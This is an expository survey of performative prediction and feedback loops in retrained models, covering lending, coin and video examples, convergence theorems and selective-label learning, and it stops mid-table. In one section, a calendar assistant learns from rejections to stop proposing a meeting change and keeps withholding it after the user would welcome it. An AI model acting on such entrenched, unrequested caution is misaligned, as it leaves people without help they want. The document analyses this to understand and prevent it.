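# Performative Prediction and Feedback Loops in AI Systems That Learn from Rejected Proposals

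## How a model's decisions become its own training data

Prediction is performative when deploying a model changes the data it later encounters. A bank's credit model affects who gets a loan and at what price, and the resulting repayment records help train the next version of the model. Navigation services change traffic by forecasting it, and a video site's predictions about what people will like influence what they watch. Machine-learning researchers gave the subject its current name and mathematical form in 2020, but economists and sociologists had studied the same problem since the 1920s. It now also arises with AI systems that suggest actions to a person and learn from which ones the person approves or rejects.

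### Training, policies and retraining

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters using examples, called training data. For a lender, each example describes a past borrower (income, debts, payment history) and has a label giving the correct answer, either "repaid" or "defaulted". The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared loss, a forecast of 20 percent default risk has a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the examples.

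A forecast affects a borrower only through the bank's policy, the rule that chooses an action. For example, the bank might lend at the standard rate when the predicted risk is below 10 percent, lend at a higher rate between 10 and 20 percent, and refuse everyone above that. Two banks with the same model and different cut-offs will therefore collect different data.

The distribution of the data is how often each kind of case occurs and how often it ends in each outcome. Textbook machine learning assumes that this distribution stays fixed, and any change in it is called distribution shift. A shift can come from outside or be caused by the deployed model itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts the ageing of a hospital's patient population, which is an outside cause, with a triage system that alters the pattern of patients' arrivals.

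Engineers usually respond to either kind of shift by retraining, which means fitting a new model to newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Performative Prediction* that practitioners tend to find this tiresome because the data keep shifting. If the old model caused the shift, the new one will probably cause another.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the bank trains a model on its past loans and deploys it. A thousand people apply. Based on the model's forecasts, the bank lends to 600 at the standard rate and 200 at the higher rate, and refuses the remaining 200. Over the next few years it records 800 repayment histories and retrains the model on those 800. The parameters change a little, so when the next thousand people apply, some fall on the other side of a cut-off from where the old model would have put them.

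The bank's own decisions have shaped the 800-row table of borrowers, and they can do this in three ways.

**The model changes outcomes.** A borrower whom the model rates as risky pays a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues open with this example. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), the price estimates that the property site Zillow publishes directly affect what houses sell for. A lender could partly remedy the problem by having its model estimate the risk of default at a given interest rate, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

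**The bank records repayment outcomes only for applicants the model approves.** It keeps the refused applications but has no label for whether those applicants would have repaid. Perhaps 150 of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid in full, but the bank can't confirm or rule this out from its records. The data is therefore lopsided even if the model hasn't changed anyone's behaviour.

**The model's decisions affect which cases arise.** People who expect a refusal may stop applying. Fybish and Susnjak describe a loop in which a group's share of the data shrinks with each round of training, in extreme cases until the group disappears from the data. The cases themselves can also change. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. When an AI system suggests actions to a person,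 the suggestions it withholds get no verdict because the person never sees them.

The difference between a missing outcome and a missing case matters in practice. A bank can count the applicants it refused and could still lend to a sample of them to see whether they repay, but it has no list of the people who never applied.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps make it come true, and self-negating if acting on it helps make it fail. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient has a high chance of dying, doctors can be led to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge, the prediction can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

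Ordinary accuracy checks mislead in both situations. The mortality model looks accurate partly because it helped to cause the deaths it predicted. The readmission model looks inaccurate because the hospital used its predictions to prevent readmissions. Retraining the readmission model may then do harm, because the new data contain many frail patients who stayed out of hospital, and the next model may rate such patients as low-risk. If the hospital drops their follow-up care as a result, they will start coming back.

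A prediction's effect on the outcome can be welcome. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can step in and help those students graduate.

### From bank runs to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would influence the activity it was about, and that this necessarily invalidated the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in their survey, *Performative Prediction*.

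In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton examined false beliefs that come true. He told a parable of a sound bank that fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. His main application was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs open to them except strikebreaking, which the unionists took as proof of their claim. Merton reported that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. The unionists' evidence was accurate, but it did not justify the exclusion because their own policy had produced it.

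Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misreading part of the definition. The belief must cause behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of those involved must think that it merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but this does not count because they know why the convention holds. Routine retraining is open to the same error as Merton's unionists. It fits the recorded outcomes and cannot distinguish those that earlier decisions caused unless somebody adds that information.

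Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts were impossible. Two mathematical replies appeared in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts. In the election case, let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the share the candidate actually wins once voters have read it. Since R(0) cannot be less than 0 and R(1) cannot be more than 1, the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the difference must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that point the forecast matches the result it causes. For instance, if voters tend to back the expected winner and R(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p, a forecast of about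 57 percent comes true.

The proof requires continuity. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay home whenever a forecast gives the candidate 50 percent or more, so that the candidate gets 40 percent of the vote after any such forecast and 60 percent after any lower one. Then no forecast can be correct. Even when a correct forecast exists, it may be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

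Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can publish predictions and observe what follows can efficiently learn to make accurate ones, even if the response jumps, provided that the forecaster may randomize. This removes much of the difficulty of finding such forecasts but raises another, because forecasts can be accurate on average and still miss every time. In the election just described, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 40 and 60 percent. Over many such elections, the average forecast and the average result would both be 50 percent, but every forecast would miss by 20 points.

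Perdomo's theorem covers much stricter standards of accuracy than a correct average, but he also shows that a predictor can meet very strict standards and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if publishing a forecast of 50 percent for everyone made each person's outcome a coin toss, the forecast would give the correct probability for the outcomes it produced. Yet a different forecast might have made outcomes far easier to predict. Good results on data that a model helped to create are therefore weak evidence that the model is good.

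The word "performative" came from philosophy. J. L. Austin used it in a 1956 BBC radio talk for utterances that do something rather than report it, such as "I do" at a wedding (described in MacKenzie and Bamford, *Counterperformativity*). The sociologist Michel Callon later applied the idea to economics. Its best-known test case is the formula for pricing options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange and concluded that the theory succeeded because traders used it and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate.

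Brisset (2017) disputes that conclusion in *On Performativity*, arguing that the formula never became self-fulfilling and that the stock market crash of October 1987 proves the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. MacKenzie and Bamford themselves point to cases where using a model undermines its assumptions. This dispute calls for caution in what follows, because it is much easier to show that a model influences its data than to show that the data have come to match it.

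Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in a paper that first appeared in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how this version differs from the work of the 1950s. The older work dealt with one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes separate predictions about many individuals, and the effects add up. The newer theory does not assume that perfect prediction is possible. It also allows the model to affect the descriptions of the cases as well as their outcomes. These changes make it possible to ask exactly when repeated retraining settles on a stable model and whether that model is any good.

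### The proposer and the reviewer

A proposer is an AI system that submits actions to a human reviewer for approval and learns from whether the reviewer accepts or rejects (vetoes) each one.

An office manager has an AI assistant that manages the team's calendar. The assistant can only propose changes to appointments, not make them. In January it proposes four times to move the Monday meeting to free the morning for client calls. She rejects all four proposals because a new colleague is in training and Monday is the only day his supervisor is in. The assistant learns from this and stops proposing the move. By April the training is over and she would gladly have the morning free. But the assistant doesn't propose the move, so she gives no verdict, and its information about Monday meetings still consists of the four rejections from January.

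A suppressed proposal is one that the system could have made but withheld because it expected a rejection. Many proposals should be suppressed. An assistant that kept asking about Mondays throughout January would have been a nuisance, and learning what a reviewer dislikes is a large part of why systems are trained on verdicts. But in April the assistant is still cautious after the reason for its caution has gone, and nothing in the ordinary course of work will reveal this. The manager may not notice either, since she mostly likes the proposals that reach her.

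This is the third channel in a pure form. Merton's depositors saw what happened when they acted on the rumour, even if they misread it, but a suppressed proposal produces no result to misread. Coding assistants, which suggest code for a programmer to accept or refuse, provide most of the direct evidence about what happens to a system that learns from rejections once it has learned to avoid them. Much of the rest is inferred from theory and from older systems, such as lending and recommendation, where researchers have studied a model's effects on its own data for longer.

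## When repeated retraining settles on a stable model

When a bank retrains its credit model on repayments that the old model influenced, the parameters may change less each time until they settle, or they may swing back and forth indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which the parameters settle. Later papers, many of them from 2026, study what happens when those conditions fail.

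### Stability and optimality

The theory starts from the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For the bank, D(θ) describes who applies for loans and how often each kind of borrower repays when the bank lends according to θ. The bank usually doesn't know this map. It can only deploy a model and collect the data that follow.

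Treating D as a function assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of the date or the model that came before it. A recession would break this assumption, and so would customers who take years to react to a new lending policy.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a case z, and let E stand for an average. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces itself:

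PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes this quantity in two ways, because it alters both the predictions and the data. The decoupled risk keeps the two effects apart. It is the loss that a model φ would have on the data that a possibly different model θ produces:

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Idealized retraining starts from the deployed model θ and picks the model φ with the lowest DPR(θ, φ). A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so that no alternative has a lower loss on the data that deploying the stable model produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest PR, which is each model's loss on the data its own deployment would produce.

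A bank can test whether its model is stable from its own records, by refitting the model to data gathered while it was in use and checking whether its parameters change. Testing whether the model is optimal is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce if deployed, and the bank has never deployed those models.

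### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each coin is marked x = 1 or x = −1. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 and forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the bias that exists whatever the forecast and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. The loss is squared error.

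In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2. A model with θ = 0 forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads for every coin. When it is deployed, coins marked 1 land heads 70 percent of the time. Training on those data gives θ = 0.2 and a forecast of 70 percent for those coins. Deploying the new model raises their frequency of heads to 74 percent, so the next round of training gives θ = 0.24. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ.

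| Deployed θ | Forecast for coins marked 1 | Frequency of heads | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.248 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.2496 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.25 |

The stable value solves θ = μ + εθ, which gives μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The optimal model forecasts an 83.3 percent chance of heads for coins that land heads 76.7 percent of the time, but its average loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model.

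Squared loss combines the squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency with the randomness of the toss itself, which is greatest for a fair coin. A bolder forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and up to θ = 0.333 this gain outweighs the added error from overstating the bias. Retraining doesn't account for the gain because it treats the latest data as fixed. If someone deployed the optimal model and kept retraining it, θ would fall to 0.267, then to 0.253, and continue towards 0.25.

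"Optimal" here means minimizing the chosen loss, which may have little to do with anyone's welfare. A bank could in principle lower its performative risk by charging doubtful borrowers so much that nearly all of them defaulted, because near-certain defaults are easy to predict.

### The convergence theorem

Retraining converges for the coin because the feedback is weak. A change in θ shifts the frequency of heads by only a fifth of that change. Perdomo and colleagues' general theorem expresses the same idea with three numbers.

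Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model changes. The theorem uses the earth mover's distance to compare two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work (amount of earth times distance carried) needed to turn one pile into the other. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is never more than ε times the distance between θ and θ′.

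Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or parameters change. Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. A loss that is flat near its minimum has a γ of zero.

By the theorem, if the ratio εβ/γ, which later papers call ρ, is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by ρ or less.

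To see why, imagine two banks that serve identical populations but start with different models, θ and θ′.

1. The banks' data differ by at most ε times the distance between the models.
2. At any given parameter value, the slopes of the two banks' average losses therefore differ by at most εβ times that distance.
3. Each bank's retrained model sits at the bottom of its own loss curve. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, a difference in slope of this size can separate the two lowest points by at most εβ/γ times the original distance.

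With ρ = 1/2, each round of retraining at least halves the distance between the banks' models, so ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. Because it shrinks distances this way, retraining is what mathematicians call a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying a contraction repeatedly leads to a single fixed point, which here is the stable model.

For the coin, β and γ both equal 2, so ρ = 0.2, and the distance to the stable value did shrink by that factor each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that no better general rate is possible when retraining uses only the latest data. In a related framework with a different measure of sensitivity, they found that averaging the two most recent datasets can raise the threshold for convergence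 from 1 to about 1.155. The gain is modest, but averaging takes little extra work if the bank has kept its old data.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is yθ. If the deployed θ is slightly positive, then y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next retraining picks θ = 1. The model then alternates between the two extremes forever, even if ε is one in a million. Engineers can add the missing curvature by penalizing large parameters, a common practice called regularization.

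Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound can be loose. In the coin example, it allows a distance of 0.4, while the actual distance is about 0.08.

### A test on credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tried out the theorem in a simulation of credit scoring. They used a public dataset of 18,357 people, with ten features for each person. About 45 percent of the people had defaulted. The simulated applicants could adjust three of the features to look safer: their use of existing credit lines, the number of lines they had open and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant shifted each of these features by ε times the weight the model gave it. The adjustments did not change who defaulted.

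The lender used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with a penalty that made γ about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only if ε was below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met that condition.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The researchers also tested a method that needs less computation because it adjusts the model by one small step after each deployment instead of refitting it completely. This method also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the stricter condition that guarantees its convergence. So a loop may still settle when it doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee convergence.

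The experiment is weaker evidence about real lending. The financial records were real, but the researchers programmed the applicants' reactions. The simulated lender also learned whether every applicant defaulted, while a real lender doesn't learn this about applicants it refuses.

### Jumps, and models that are hard to find

The sensitivity condition excludes sudden jumps in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of retraining with such a jump. A model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Deploying 0 makes every outcome 1, so retraining gives 1, which makes every outcome 0, so retraining gives 0 again, and the cycle repeats forever. Retraining doesn't settle from any other starting point either, because no number in the range matches the outcome it causes. The optimal model is θ = 1/2, with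 a loss of 0.25, but retraining moves away from it immediately.

People create such jumps when they act on a prediction only if it crosses a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so two nearly identical students can receive different treatment. The effect on retraining depends on how the scores are spread. In a large and varied population, a small change to the model moves only a few people across the cut-off, and the data as a whole may change smoothly. If many people have almost the same score, the same change can move them all across at once.

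If the data change without jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions, even when the feedback is strong, but finding it may be infeasible. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Another such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone.

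The proof builds other hard problems into the way a population responds. Suppose that retraining turns each model x into g(x), so a stable model satisfies g(x) = x. For any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, we can choose a population for which g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x). This g has the same fixed points as T, but it moves x only a small fraction λ of the way to T(x). When λ is small, ρ is barely above 1, and the only other change is that the search must be more precise. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the difficulty persists with squared loss and a response that is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. In the worst case, any method that explores the population by retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

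These results rule out a fast method for all populations, assuming that PPAD problems are as hard as they appear. They don't establish that the customers of a bank or the users of a video site respond in such an awkward way. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a more orderly response, in which part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, for example, the time people spend watching a video might equal its quality, q, plus b times the watch time that the site predicted, because the site promotes videos with high predictions. If b = 3, plain retraining triples any error in each round. A penalty of strength δ on large predictions changes the update to

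new prediction = (q + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

With δ = 6, each round multiplies the error by 3/7, and the predictions settle at q/4. These predictions are on the wrong scale but rank the videos correctly.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that an added penalty can eliminate the meaningful stable models. In Hardt's example, the ranking stays correct because promotion has the same effect, b, on every video. If b varies from video to video, the penalized model can rank them in the wrong order.

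If the environment responds to the model in an orderly way, the stable value can also be calculated from the first few rounds of retraining. In the coin example, θ rose by 0.04 and then by 0.008. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.2, which is ε, so μ = 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Without any more retraining, μ and ε give both the stable value, 0.25, and the optimal value, 0.333. Hardt notes that the method fails if the environment is drifting for other reasons, because the changes in the model then have more than one cause.

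### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the jumps and the hardness result by letting the learner randomize over a mixture, which is a set of models, each with a probability. For each case, the learner draws a model from the mixture and uses it, and the resulting data depend on the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data produced this way.

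Their theorem relies on an idea from online learning, where a learner chooses a model in each round and only then finds out the loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best over those rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. This must hold for every sequence of losses, including one an opponent chooses after seeing each model. Several common methods are no-regret for suitable losses, including gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each case.

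The theorem is that if a learner runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks at random from the T models it used, the resulting mixture is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T.

1. In round t the learner deploys θₜ and observes a case drawn from D(θₜ). The loss on that case counts as the loss for the round. The case depends on θₜ, but this does no harm, because the no-regret guarantee covers opponents who react to the model.
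2. By that guarantee, the average loss of the deployed models on the observed cases exceeds the average loss of any fixed model on the same cases by at most regret/T.
3. Each observed case is a random draw, so its loss may be above or below the expected loss for that round. Given everything that happened earlier, these deviations average zero, and the comparison in step 2 therefore also holds for expected losses.
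4. Averaging over the T rounds is the same as picking one of the T models at random. The comparison is therefore exactly the definition of a stable mixture.

None of the steps uses any property of D. The feedback may be strong and may jump.

The threshold example illustrates the theorem if each new model is fitted to all outcomes so far instead of only the latest ones. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, while the outcomes split about evenly between 0 and 1. No fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on those outcomes, so the mixture is nearly stable. Individual predictions still miss by about one half, much like the randomized election forecasts described earlier.

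Gradient descent may need to deploy a great many models to reach a small gap, and each deployment is expensive. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. They give an algorithm that needs roughly d × log(1/gap) deployments, where d is the number of parameters, and prove that for small gaps no algorithm can do much better. The algorithm greatly reduces the number of deployments for a credit model with ten parameters, but it doesn't help with a neural network that has billions.

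The same paper shows that if the classical conditions from the original theory hold and ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Randomization is therefore needed only when the original theory's guarantees don't apply. The averaging result requires a slightly stronger form of stability, which the paper's algorithm provides.

The guarantee requires a convex loss, one whose graph never curves downwards. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, and Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture leaves a gap of at least 1/4. The guarantee also requires the data to respond to the model drawn, not to the lottery as a whole. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a borrower who applies several times because they know the bank picks a model at random.

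### From predictions to policies

Many systems choose a sequence of actions, each of which affects what they can do next. In reinforcement learning, a learner moves through situations called states, takes actions, receives rewards and looks for the policy with the highest total reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to cases where deploying a policy changes the environment, including the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. A stable policy earns the most in the environment it creates, but it may not be optimal, because a different policy could earn more in the environment that it would create.

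Their smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable, since both actions then have a reward of 1/2 and the learner gains nothing by switching. But suppose ε = 0.2 and the policy chooses a a quarter of the time. The reward is now 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, for an average of 0.525. Choosing a occasionally raises the reward for b enough to increase the average. A learner that retrained on these data would drop a because it has the lower reward, and the average would fall back to 0.5.

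Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner adds a strong enough penalty. The penalty their proof requires can be very large, because it grows with the number of states and contains a factor that reaches 10,000 when the learner discounts each future step by 10 percent.

The study tested retraining in a simulated grid where one agent steers towards a goal and others can override its moves by giving up a little reward. This is a rough model of an AI system working under supervision, although the overseers were also programs. With the penalty held fixed, retraining settled when the overseers responded gradually to changes in the first agent's policy, but not when they responded very abruptly. When their responses were moderately abrupt, it settled only if the penalty was large enough.

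Their analysis of limited data adds a condition that the coin example doesn't have. The learner gets data about the new environment only from the actions its current policy takes. It can improve on that policy only if the policy at least occasionally reaches the states and takes the actions that the best policy would. Researchers call this condition overlap or coverage. Without it, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

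Randomization is less powerful for policies than for predictions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two standards of stability for a mixture of policies. A mixture is locally stable if no change of action looks worthwhile in the states its policies visit, weighting each state by how often they visit it. It is globally stable if no alternative policy would earn more reward in the same environments, even one that spends its time in states the deployed policies rarely reach.

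Mandal proves that a learner can always approach local stability, however the environment responds. He shows that the same is not true of global stability, using a chain of unrewarded states with a lasting reward at one exit and nothing at the other. In this example, a mixture can be perfectly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed margin. Mixtures get closer to global stability if a policy can change the probabilities of moving between states only within a limited range. A gap remains, and Mandal shows that no algorithm can close it by learning only from what happens under the policies it deploys.

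Other researchers have changed the assumptions or the goal. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment adjust to a new policy over several rounds. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier algorithms for aiming only at stable policies, which can be inferior, and seeks optimal ones directly.

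### What a stable model can miss

A stable model can perform very poorly. Farina and Perdomo cite worst-case examples in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The coin example shows the same thing when μ = 0, ε = 0.8 and θ can range from −1/2 to 1/2. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, so it converges, as the convergence theorem guarantees, to θ = 0, where every forecast is 50 percent and every coin is fair. The loss there is 0.25, the highest of any model in this range. A model with θ = 1/2 would have a loss of only 0.10, because its confident forecasts would make 90 percent of the coins land as predicted.

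Strong feedback can even make a stable model rank items in reverse order. In Hardt's video example with b = 3 and no penalty, the only stable prediction is −q/2, which ranks the best videos last. Retraining wouldn't reach this prediction from other starting points, but a site that started with it would see its predictions confirmed.

Real learners also work with samples. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that convergence doesn't establish how uncertain the resulting parameters are, since errors from one round affect the data in the next. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the model passes the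 test but fails after release. Using German employment records, they also found that the more people a job centre assigns to training based on its predictions, the weaker the guarantee that what it learns will hold for the population.

The most important limitation for systems that stop taking actions they predict will go badly is that a case that never occurs under D(θ) adds nothing to the decoupled risk, whatever the model would have predicted for it. Two models that disagree only about such cases have the same loss, so retraining does not favor the correct one. Hardt's results exclude this situation by assuming that every kind of case continues to appear after deployment, however rarely, and the coverage condition of Mandal and colleagues serves a similar purpose. The calendar assistant violates both assumptions because it gets no new verdicts on Monday meetings. Retraining it on all its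 records produces the same low estimate for those meetings as before, so the estimate is stable.

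## Learning when only accepted cases reveal their outcome

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only by lending the money. When a decision-maker observes outcomes only for the cases it accepted, researchers call the problem selective labels, or one-sided feedback. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term "selective labels" from a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court that keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns what that person would have done if released. The convergence theorem for retraining does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the learner sees every outcome.

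### What lenders' records leave out

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses data on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9 percent of them, and 2 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The outcome is therefore known for about 3,300 applications, including about 67 defaults, and unknown for nearly 4,100.

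A lender can train and test a model on funded loans alone, which is called the "known good-bad" approach. It can also use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes. A simple version fits a model to the funded loans and treats its forecasts for the other applicants as if they were real outcomes. This works if funded and refused applicants with the same records would repay equally often, and if every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan. A strict cut-off breaks the second condition because nobody below it can get a loan.

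Coston and colleagues used models of the bank's data to generate artificial funding decisions and defaults for every applicant, to see how much the missing outcomes matter. Tests on funded applicants alone understated the gap in predicted risk between people from disadvantaged regions and everyone else, and overstated the accuracy of models trained only on funded loans.

Many refusals are correct, though. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. Loans that Kreditech had granted without scoring the customer defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans it had approved after scoring. The company accepted about two-thirds of the applicants it scored. If the unscored customers were typical of all applicants, the refused applicants would have defaulted about three times as often as the accepted ones.

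*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, against data from a randomized trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. It found only modest potential for improving credit models. Correcting the way lenders evaluate their models was more promising. The results suggested that using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept could raise a lender's profit by about 8 percent.

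*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden, such as whether an untested patient has a disease, from labels that come into being only on acceptance, such as whether a loan applicant repays or defaults. A proposal that an AI system suppresses is like a refused loan, because the reviewer's verdict, like repayment or default, comes into being only if the proposal is submitted.

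### A greedy lender and a creditworthy group

In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) study a lender that repeatedly retrains on all the outcomes it has seen and funds anyone whose predicted value is above a cut-off. They call this learner greedy because it never makes a loan just to gain information. They prove that it can refuse a creditworthy group forever, even if it starts with known outcomes for a random sample of applicants.

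In the proof, one applicant in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with other applicants, so the bank can't learn about the group from loans to other people. Suppose the average profit on loans to the group is $100 above the bank's cut-off, profits on individual loans have a standard deviation of $1,000, and the starting sample includes 25 members of the group. The average of 25 loans has a standard error of $200, so the bank's first estimate has about a 31 percent chance of falling below the cut-off.

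If the bank's first estimate for a group falls below the cut-off, the bank refuses every later applicant from that group. It gets no more outcomes for the group, so its estimate never changes. Each refusal costs $100 in expected profit, which comes to about $100,000 over 10,000 applicants and keeps growing at the same rate. Even if the first estimate is high enough, a run of bad loans can later push it below the cut-off, and lending to the group then stops. The proof concerns groups whose true value is only slightly above the cut-off. The bank is much less likely to misjudge a group far above it.

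Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Their lender funds anyone for whom

predicted value + bonus > cut-off.

The bonus is a multiple of √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where x is the applicant's list of features and A summarizes the features of everyone whose outcome the lender has seen. It is large for applicants unlike those already in the data and shrinks as similar applicants are added. For the separate group, it behaves like a standard error. With a bonus of two standard errors, the bank would start by adding $400 to its estimate, so it would keep lending even if the estimate were $100 below the cut-off. After 400 loans, the bonus would be $100. The bank would then stop only if its estimate were more than $100 below the cut-off, which is very unlikely for a group whose true average is $100 above it.

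With this rule, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Reducing the average loss to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The paper's guarantee for a lender that funds everyone for a while and then freezes its model requires about 1/ε³ rounds.

The researchers tested the method on ten public datasets, including credit, bank-marketing and reoffending records. Each learner started with 5 percent of the data and then saw outcomes only for the cases it accepted. The loss for a wrong decision was the distance between the case's expected value and the cut-off. Across two types of model and two cut-offs, the method had a lower total loss than the greedy learner in 37 of 40 comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely.

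| Dataset | Model | Share of cases below cut-off | Greedy learner's loss | Loss with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | Linear | 50% | 46.98 | 14.89 |
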